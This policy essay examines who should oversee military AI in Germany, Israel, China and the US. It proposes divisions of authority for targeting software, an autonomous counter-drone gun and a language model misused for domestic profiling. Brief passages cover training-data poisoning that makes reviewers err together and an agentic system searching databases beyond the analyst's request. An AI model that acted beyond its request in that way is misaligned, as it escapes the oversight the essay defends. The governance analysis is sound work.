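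The Bundestag's power to approve deployments doesn't directly cover software updates. If it approves 500 soldiers for a year and the army installs a new model that ranks targets in the third month, the government needn't return for a vote, because the mission, the area and the number of soldiers haven't changed. Members who dislike the model could end the whole deployment, but that would be a disproportionate way to remove one tool. They have more influence when the mandate comes up for renewal, since the government may drop a contested tool to secure votes.

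The law can still cover some decision support, though. In 2003, as the Iraq war approached, German crews flew in NATO radar aircraft over Turkey. The planes carried no weapons, and the government argued that it didn't need the Bundestag's consent. The Constitutional Court disagreed in 2008, because the crews could well have been drawn into fighting. By that reasoning, German soldiers who supply an ally with computer-generated targets might need a mandate even if they never fire. But because the court looked at what the soldiers were likely to become involved in, replacing an analyst with software in an operation that the Bundestag has already approved wouldn't require a new vote.

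The Bundestag's control of money is more precise. By long-standing practice, the defence ministry submits contracts worth more than €25 million to the budget committee before signing them. This control allowed legislators to delay arming the Heron TP drones that Germany leased from Israel. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then the junior partner in government, refused to support arming them, and the committee released money for the missiles only in April 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. Critics could say that the delay left German soldiers without protection, while supporters could answer that elected members had argued about the weapon in public before the army had it.

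A price threshold works well for missiles but poorly for software. A €30 million order for lorries needs the committee's approval, while a €5 million change to targeting software doesn't. The ministry could also spend €160 million on eight separate €20 million upgrades without a vote. If it bought them all under one contract, the committee would vote once, before anyone knew what the later versions would do. The committee could fix this by attaching a condition to its approval, for example that the ministry must report any update that changes how the system selects targets.

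Germany is strongest at finding out about failures. Any soldier can write to the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Armed Forces without going through superiors, and the commissioner can demand files and visit units unannounced. The defence committee can turn itself into a committee of inquiry, and must do so if a quarter of its members ask. In the US House of Representatives, by contrast, the minority generally can't force an investigation. The German committee opened an inquiry after a German colonel ordered a 2009 air strike on two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed many civilians. The defence minister at the time of the strike lost his place in the cabinet over how the ministry had handled information about it.

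German law also protects some individual refusals. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff declined to work on a military software project because his superiors couldn't rule out that it would support the war in Iraq. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared him on grounds of conscience. The case established that writing code for an army can raise the same questions of conscience as firing a gun, though his refusal didn't stop the software.

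### Israel's lawyers and judges

Israel's 1976 Basic Law on the army puts the army under the authority of the cabinet as a whole and makes the chief of staff subordinate to the defence minister. Israel has published no counterpart to US Directive 3000.09 that names who must approve a targeting system. The best-known account of such a decision is +972's investigation of Lavender, a targeting system. Its sources said Lavender was approved for wide use about two weeks into the Gaza war, after intelligence staff had checked several hundred results by hand. They didn't describe a decision by the cabinet or parliament.

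The army disputes the investigation. The Cove points out that either the investigation was right and the army's procedures couldn't cope with the pace of the war, or the army was right and its procedures were adequate, but it hasn't documented them well enough for an outsider to confirm that.

The most important internal check is the Military Advocate General, the army's senior lawyer, whose office advises on weapons, targets and rules for opening fire. The Military Advocate General follows the attorney general rather than the chief of staff on legal questions, which gives the office more independence than an ordinary staff officer has. But its lawyers also advise on operations whose legality the office may later have to investigate.

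In Israel, the Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defence Committee can question officers and ministers, mostly in secret. It cannot veto a targeting system, and the governing coalition usually holds a majority on it. The courts are more open than those of most countries at war, because Palestinians as well as Israelis can petition the High Court of Justice. In 2006 the court neither banned targeted killings nor approved them in general. It required convincing information about each target, arrest rather than killing where feasible, and an independent investigation afterwards.

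A model's unexplained score would hardly meet the first condition, but a victim's family could ask the court to examine the score only after learning that software was involved. Judges also tend to defer to the army during fighting. In 2018 the court rejected a challenge to the rules for opening fire at protesters along the Gaza border.

Failures become public quickly when someone powerful demands an answer. In April 2024 Israeli strikes killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen, most of them foreigners. The army published findings within days and dismissed two officers. Most Palestinian victims have no government able to apply that kind of pressure. Even the army's top lawyer, Military Advocate General Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, turned to the press. She resigned in October 2025 after admitting that she had approved the leak of a video that appeared to show soldiers abusing a detainee.

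### China's party and its machines

China's army belongs to the Communist Party, whose Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping, commands the forces and controls what they buy. The state has a commission of the same name, with the same members. The National People's Congress approves the defence budget as a total and has never rejected one. Inside the army, political commissars share authority with commanders, and party committees make major decisions together. This arrangement fits what Huntington called subjective control.

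Autonomous weapons ought to appeal to the Chinese Communist Party. A drone can't sympathise with protesters, as General Xu Qinxian may have done in 1989. The army's press has also complained for years that some officers can't judge a situation or cope with the unexpected, and software might make up for these weaknesses.

But the party has at least three reasons to distrust military AI. A weapon that operates without a radio link can't receive the party's orders, and a drone that misread a ship near Taiwan could start a war that Xi hadn't chosen. A commissar can't question a neural network about its loyalty, so control passes to whoever trains and updates it. The party also has reason to doubt its suppliers. In 2024 it expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run weapons procurement, for bribery. If officials took bribes to buy equipment, its test results may also be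 false.

The Chinese Communist Party prizes obedience, so it might welcome decision-support software but limit weapons that choose their own targets. Software that sends every unit's data to headquarters lets senior leaders watch their officers more closely, while a weapon that chooses its own targets leaves those leaders with less control. This is an inference from how the party governs, since China doesn't publish its approval rules.

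China's diplomacy only partly fits the inference. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which keeps that decision at the top. But China's 2018 paper for the UN talks counted a weapon as unacceptable only if it was impossible to switch off. Almost any drone with a stop button falls outside that definition, which left China free to build them.

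The Chinese Communist Party's greatest difficulty may be finding out about failures. Harsh punishment deters disobedience, but it also gives officers a reason to hide a weapon's faults. In January 2026 the party put Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior general, under investigation, leaving Xi and one other active member on the Central Military Commission, which had begun with seven. The public learns even less about failures. In 2024 American officials revealed that a new Chinese submarine had apparently sunk beside a pier in Wuhan, and China's embassy in Washington said it had no information to provide.

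### What nine publics accept

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Three were non-lethal, such as finding safe evacuation routes, and three involved lethal force. Within each group, the AI's role ranged from advising to acting independently.

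In every country people preferred the non-lethal uses, and they gave the lowest rating to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. That rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. The gap between lethal and non-lethal uses was smaller in China and Taiwan, where overall support was higher. Chinese respondents may have been cautious about criticising their army, but that wouldn't explain the result in democratic Taiwan.

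The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support, other things being equal. Willingness to use military force came next, at 0.17. Moral opposition to letting machines decide on life and death had almost no connection with support across the six uses together, though it predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system. People who saw more risks in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared that rivals would have it, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish the reason.

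Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries. Public opinion in Britain, Germany and China therefore differs much less than the three countries' systems for controlling their armies, so opinion about military AI probably doesn't explain those systems. The sample didn't include Israelis.

The survey found support for keeping a human involved in lethal force, but it doesn't show which human people would trust. Its questions about trust were about whether China, Russia and the United States behave responsibly in the world, not about generals, ministers, legislators, judges or companies. Someone who wants "human control" may picture a soldier with a finger on a switch, or a parliament that votes on the weapon first. A pollster could find out by describing a faulty targeting system and asking who should have the power to switch it off.

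## Dividing the authority for three systems

No overseer passes all five tests (knowledge, time, power to stop, independence and answerability) for every decision, so the right division of authority depends on the system. Three imaginary American systems show how much it can vary: software that nominates targets, a weapon that shoots down drones within seconds, and a general-purpose model that military analysts could use against their own country. The tables propose a division for each system, and these divisions differ from current American law in several places. The tables leave out funding because Congress funds all three systems and can withdraw the money.

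### Software that nominates targets

Suppose a headquarters uses software that combines imagery, intercepted messages and old records to recommend 500 targets a day. Staff check each recommendation before anyone attacks.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can veto | Who must be told | Who investigates a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses, error limits, fielding | Civilian defence officials | The head of independent testing, unless the defence secretary overrules | Congress's defence committees | GAO, Congress's auditor |
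| Confidence setting and review time | Civilian officials set a minimum, and the commander may be stricter | The defence secretary | Everyone who checks targets | The Pentagon's inspector general |
| Starting an operation | The commander | Superiors, up to the president | The Pentagon | Investigators from outside the command |
| Approving a target | An officer whom the commander names | The operator, unless the commander overrules in writing | The commander | Investigators from outside the command |
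| Suspending the software | A commander for one unit, the Pentagon for all | The defence secretary | The vendor and every unit that uses it | Independent testers |

The operator's veto only forces a second look, though officers may object to it most, on the grounds that an army can't work if analysts can block their superiors. If operators reject 50 of the 500 recommendations and an officer spends ten minutes on each rejection, the reviews would take about one shift. The commander could overrule an operator by citing evidence that the operator didn't have, but couldn't do so just to move faster.

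The testers' veto would be new. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's testing office evaluates the weapons it oversees but has no vote on whether to field them. One argument against giving it a vote is that testers may be too cautious, since nobody blames them when a useful system arrives late. The veto should therefore apply only when a system misses a limit that civilian officials have already set. If the error limit is 2% and the software errs 6% of the time, the testers could block it, and the secretary could overrule them only by personally signing to accept the risk.

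The vendor can't veto anything here, but it should have to disclose what it knows. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that every military AI system come with a standard "model card" listing gaps in the training data, known faults and uncertified uses. Such a card might have helped with the Maven targeting system. Maven's image recognition was trained on footage of Afghanistan and was of little use when the Pentagon tried it on refugee movements in Ukraine.

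### Three reviewers, one mistake

Several people may check a target before a strike. If each of three reviewers misses 10% of faulty recommendations and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a fault is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that in 5% of faulty cases, a misleading output causes all three reviewers to miss the fault. For example, an old record might label a school as a barracks, and the software might display that label with a confidence of 0.97. If each reviewer still misses 10% of faults overall, each must miss about 5.3% of the remaining cases. The chance that all three independently miss a fault is then 0.95 × 0.053³, or about 0.014%. Adding the 5% gives a total of just over 5%, about fifty times the 0.1% expected if all their misses were independent.

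| Reviewers | Faults that pass, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Three, with unrelated mistakes | 10 |
| Three, all deceived together in 5% of faulty cases | 501 |
| Four, all deceived together in 5% of faulty cases | 500 |
| The same three, plus one who misses 30% of faults but uses a separate source | 150 |

A fourth reviewer who looks at the same screen as the first three adds almost nothing, but a much less careful reviewer with separate information, such as drone footage from that morning, stops 70% of the faults that the others let through.

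Ordinary performance checks wouldn't reveal the problem, because each reviewer catches 90% of faults either way. The Pentagon would have to study the faults that everyone missed, or plant errors in the shared database as well as in the list of recommendations.

The 5% figure is only an illustration, but reviewers do share sources. Staff at Minab looked at the same outdated record several times. In *Winning by the Rules*, Wood and Hamilton (2026) describe three American reviews of an autonomous weapon: lawyers ask whether forces could use it lawfully, senior officials ask whether it meets policy, and testers measure what it can do. All three "draw on the same underlying evidence". Vincent reports that Hegseth's September memorandum made one task force the repository for technical data and "common hazard assessments" in every safety review of counter-drone weapons. An enemy could also cause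 a shared error on purpose by tampering with training data so that a model consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones.

A common repository saves work and stops two offices from using different figures, so the Pentagon should probably keep it. But each overseer also needs some information from other sources. Operators could have recent imagery, and commanders could have reports of what earlier strikes hit. Testers could use cases that the vendor has never seen. Auditors could read the original logs and hear complaints from outside the armed forces. If they all use the same language model to summarise this material, they will again depend on a single source.

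### A defect in the middle of a war

In the third week of a war, the vendor of the targeting software reports a defect. When the software has no recent picture of a site, it reuses the old label and shows as much confidence as it would with a recent picture. About 60 of the 500 daily recommendations concern such sites, and the vendor estimates that nine of the 60 are wrong. The commander wants to continue because the software is finding missile launchers that have been killing troops. Six weeks ago, Pentagon officials waived a test that might have exposed the defect, and nobody has told Congress about the waiver.

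Under NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI, the vendor can't switch the software off or send a corrected version without the government's approval. But everyone should believe the vendor's account of the fault and treat the 60 recommendations as suspect until a test shows otherwise, because the vendor knows the model well and is admitting something that could cost it money. The report should go to the independent testers as well as to the office that bought the software, which might prefer to keep the fault quiet.

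The commander's decision stands for the other 440 recommendations, because the defect doesn't affect them and the commander knows best how a pause would harm the troops. The commander is overruled on the 60 suspect ones, because the vendor's report has identified the risk and the law of war requires any feasible check. At ten minutes each, checking the 60 takes ten hours of staff time a day, which two reviewers can manage in a shift. The unit might also return to an earlier version of the software, an option that *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* recommends states keep under their own control. That would help only if testers had confirmed that the earlier version didn't have the defect.

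The officials who waived the test didn't know about this defect, so the commander can't cite the waiver as proof that the Pentagon accepted the risk. The waiver should stop covering the 60 sites as soon as the report arrives. The official who granted it shouldn't renew it alone, because taking the defect seriously would mean admitting that the waiver was a mistake. The head of testing should have to agree, and if the two disagree, the defence secretary should decide, because the secretary answers to an elected president. Even the secretary can't waive the duty to verify targets, because that duty comes from the law of war, not Pentagon policy.

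Congress can't stop the software that week, and it may have no right to know about the waiver. The notice rule, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, covers waivers under Directive 3000.09 or a successor. The Directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so the rule probably doesn't cover a waiver for targeting software. If the waiver had been for an autonomous drone, the Pentagon would be 12 days late in reporting it, but the section doesn't cancel unreported waivers.

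Congress could fix this by extending the notice rule to software that recommends targets and suspending any waiver whose notice is overdue until the notice arrives. The suspension would only bring back the requirement that officials had waived, and a notice takes an afternoon to write, though officials might object that a clerk's mistake could disable a system during a battle. To address that, the law could also let them restore the waiver by sending the notice.

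Suppose forces had struck one of the nine wrong targets the day before the vendor's report. The commander and the official who signed the waiver would both have a stake in the inquiry's findings, so neither should run it. Investigators from outside the command should examine the strike, and GAO should examine the waiver. The investigators and GAO would both need the vendor's records of when its engineers first noticed the fault. If the engineers had known for a month, much of the blame would shift to the vendor.

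### A weapon that must fire within seconds

Suppose an automatic gun protects an American air base from drones. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 50 metres a second. If hills hide it until it is a kilometre away, the base has 20 seconds to destroy it. If ten drones arrive together, one operator has two seconds for each, which is less than the roughly three seconds ARI thinks a person needs.

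| Decision | Who decides | Who can veto | Who must be told | Who investigates a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it may fire at, where, and with what error rate | Civilian defence officials | The head of testing; the aviation regulator for bases at home | Congress's defence committees | GAO |
| Switching it on | The base commander | Superiors; the aviation regulator, through conditions agreed beforehand | Air traffic controllers and every agency that flies drones nearby | The Pentagon's inspector general |
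| Firing each shot | No person; the software fires within the limits | The operator, if there is time | The base commander, afterwards | Safety investigators from outside the base |
| Switching it off | The operator or the commander | No one, though the commander can order it back on | Troops who depend on it | Safety investigators from outside the base |

The operator of the air base gun has a much smaller share of the authority than the operator of the targeting software, who can reject any one of 500 recommendations and let the others go ahead. The gun's operator can stop it after noticing an airliner on the screen but can't judge each shot, so requiring approval for every shot would mostly make the operator someone to blame.

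Most of the authority that the operator loses goes to the base commander, who decides when to switch the gun on. Suppose 1,000 objects fly near the base in a quiet week, and five are hostile drones. If the gun mistakes 1% of the harmless objects for drones, it will fire at about ten birds, balloons and hobby aircraft, twice the number of real threats. During an attack, there might be 40 hostile drones among 50 objects, and the same gun would fire at a harmless object in about one of every ten such attacks. The commander's choice of when to switch it on therefore affects safety more than the operator's reflexes do.

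Australian doctrine, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it, separates what commanders have (responsibility, authority and accountability) from what they do (decide and lead). A commander can therefore let the gun select each shot and still be responsible for the result.

The aviation regulator's veto needs more justification, because it gives a civilian body outside the Pentagon some control over how a base protects itself. Two incidents near El Paso, Texas, in February 2026 show why it is useful. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the city's airspace for a planned ten days, then reopened it within hours. According to officials quoted by DW, the FAA feared that a military anti-drone laser could endanger aircraft, and the Army had gone ahead without waiting for a meeting planned for 20 February.

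The Trump administration blamed drones from Mexican drug cartels. But an American official told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public, that the border agency had fired the laser with the Pentagon's permission and that the target now appeared to have been a party balloon. Within two weeks, the military used a laser to bring down one of the border agency's drones, according to OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026).

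None of these accounts indicates that a laser chose its own target, so the mistakes were probably human. The people firing apparently didn't know what else was in the air. Better communication with the border agency might have saved its drone, which is why the base must notify every agency that flies nearby under the division in the table.

The military must already formally notify the FAA when it acts against a drone in American airspace. A veto would give the FAA more power, but the FAA should use it before an attack. It could approve certain firing directions and altitudes, and agree on a signal that clears the airspace. Once drones are approaching, the commander should be able to fire within those limits without calling anyone.

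Directive 3000.09 exempts this gun from senior review. The exemption makes sense for individual purchases, since a base under threat shouldn't wait for three senior signatures. But civilian officials should still set error limits once for the whole class of weapon. The Directive binds only the Defense Department, so if the Pentagon lent the gun to a border agency, the agency wouldn't have to follow the Directive, but the Pentagon could make the error limits a condition of the loan.

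### A model that analysts could turn on citizens

Suppose military analysts use a language model to summarise reports on foreign shipping. Then someone uploads 40,000 number plates recorded near a protest and asks the model to match each one to a name, an employer and a list of friends. At one second per plate, the model finishes in about 11 hours. The armed forces haven't bought or fielded anything new, so this use wouldn't trigger the reviews that a new weapon has to pass.

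| Decision | Who decides | Who can veto | Who must be told | Who investigates a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the military may profile people at home, and on what grounds | Congress, by statute | The president, unless Congress overrides; the courts | The public | Congressional committees |
| Searching for a person in the United States | A judge, at the agency's request | The agency's own lawyers | Congressional committees, through a yearly count | GAO |
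| Connecting the model to new personal data | The civilian head of the agency | A judge, if the data cover people in the United States | Congressional committees, before the connection | GAO |
| Analysing foreign intelligence | Analysts and their commanders | Civilian defence officials | The agency's inspector general, if something goes wrong | The inspector general |

Congress has a larger role with this model than with the targeting software, for which it mostly receives notices and orders audits. Here it decides the main question, whether the military may compile files on protesters at all. Congress is slow, but this decision can wait for a vote, unlike the response to an incoming drone, and it takes little technical knowledge. The executive is a poor judge because it might benefit from the files, and the people in them are voters who may never learn that the files exist.

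NSPM-11 leaves much of this open, because it forbids only unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. If no statute prevents the military from combining records it already holds lawfully, the memorandum may not prevent it either. An agency head who wants the profiles would also be responsible for refusing them.

The memorandum also directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to begin joint exchanges of data and AI models by 3 October 2026. These exchanges would save an analyst tracing a weapons shipment from having to ask three agencies for its route, but they could also let one agency's model search records that another collected for a different purpose. The memorandum doesn't require anyone to tell Congress which data the agencies connect. In the table, each new connection is therefore a separate decision, even when the software stays the same.

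Analysts sometimes have good reasons to look up people in the United States, such as a foreign spy's contacts, and they could still do so if each search required a judge's approval. Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978, already consider secret requests of this kind. In an emergency, an agency could search first and apply within two days. An agency would have trouble getting approval to identify 40,000 people near a protest, which is a good reason to require approval.

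The safeguard should control access to the database, because the wording of a request may not reveal which data will be searched. Just Security describes plans for "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would carry out several steps by themselves. An analyst might ask such a system who organised a protest, and the system might search number plates to find the answer, even though the analyst never mentioned them. Keeping the database locked until a judge approves would apply the same limit to people and programs.

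Analysts have no authority to decide what surveillance the country allows, but they may be the only people outside the agency's leadership who see a suspicious request. They need a lawful way to report it to cleared committee staff without asking their commander first.

### Is divided authority too slow?

Few of the officials in these tables could delay a commander during an attack, although each has the power to say no. An operator of the targeting software can hold up a target until the commander answers. The operator of the air-base gun can stop it, and nobody has to approve a shot. The testers, the regulator and the legislature do their work before or after the fighting.

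Delay before fielding is harder to dismiss. According to Wood and Hamilton, testing and evaluating an AI system can take longer than building the next version. If a review takes six weeks and a new version appears every four, forces that use only reviewed software will always be using an old version. Reviewers who start only when the product is finished can also find a fault that the developer has already built into several later versions.

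Wood and Hamilton would place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to review systems during development. The advisers could find faults while they are still easy to fix. But the firm would choose when to consult them, and they might come to rely on what its engineers tell them. The advisers could help prepare the evidence, while testers outside the firm keep a secret set of test cases for the final check.

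Some steps can be merged without losing anything. Hegseth's September memorandum ordered a single department-wide process for permission to connect counter-drone systems to military networks, to cut the time from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed their tests. Removing four of five offices that all read the same form reduces safety only a little, because they aren't independent checks, but removing the only office with its own test results would reduce it a lot.

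Unclear authority wastes time too. Before the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09, people who wanted a review didn't always know how to start one. A source described the problem to Breaking Defense (2023) as "Who do I talk to." Naming one person for each decision and setting a deadline would help. If a reviewer hasn't answered within ten days, the request should go to that reviewer's superior rather than count as approved.

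Even so, some good systems would arrive late, and people might die as a result. For a base already under attack, officials could allow a weapon that has passed only basic safety tests, with permission that expires after 30 days. Vincent reports that officials must now record the "risk of inaction" for counter-drone equipment. They should also record the risks of approval, such as shooting down another agency's drone.

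### Who takes the blame?

Alexander Hamilton complained that members of a committee can shift blame to one another. His complaint applies to any division of authority. After a bad strike, the operator could blame the software, the vendor could blame the commander, the commander could cite the waiver, and the official who signed the waiver could point out that Congress never objected.

Giving each decision to a named person makes this harder. With the defective targeting software, the vendor answers for reporting the fault promptly, the official for the waiver, and the commander for the decision to continue. An operator who approved a suspect target without checking it answers for that approval. These are separate failures, so proving one doesn't excuse the others.

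The objection still has some force, because an inquiry might find five small failures and recommend that nobody resign. A court may also be unable to convict anyone if each person acted reasonably on bad information. So one senior official should answer publicly for the system as a whole, and the Pentagon should name that official before fielding the system. For the targeting software, this would be the official who approved its use. If the separate checks failed together, that official would have to explain why to Congress.

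Officials must not use notice to Congress to pass on blame for their decisions. If the Pentagon sends a committee a 400-page report that mentions a waiver on page 312, it is fair to criticise the committee for missing it. But the official who granted the waiver is still responsible for it, because members of Congress were only told about the decision.
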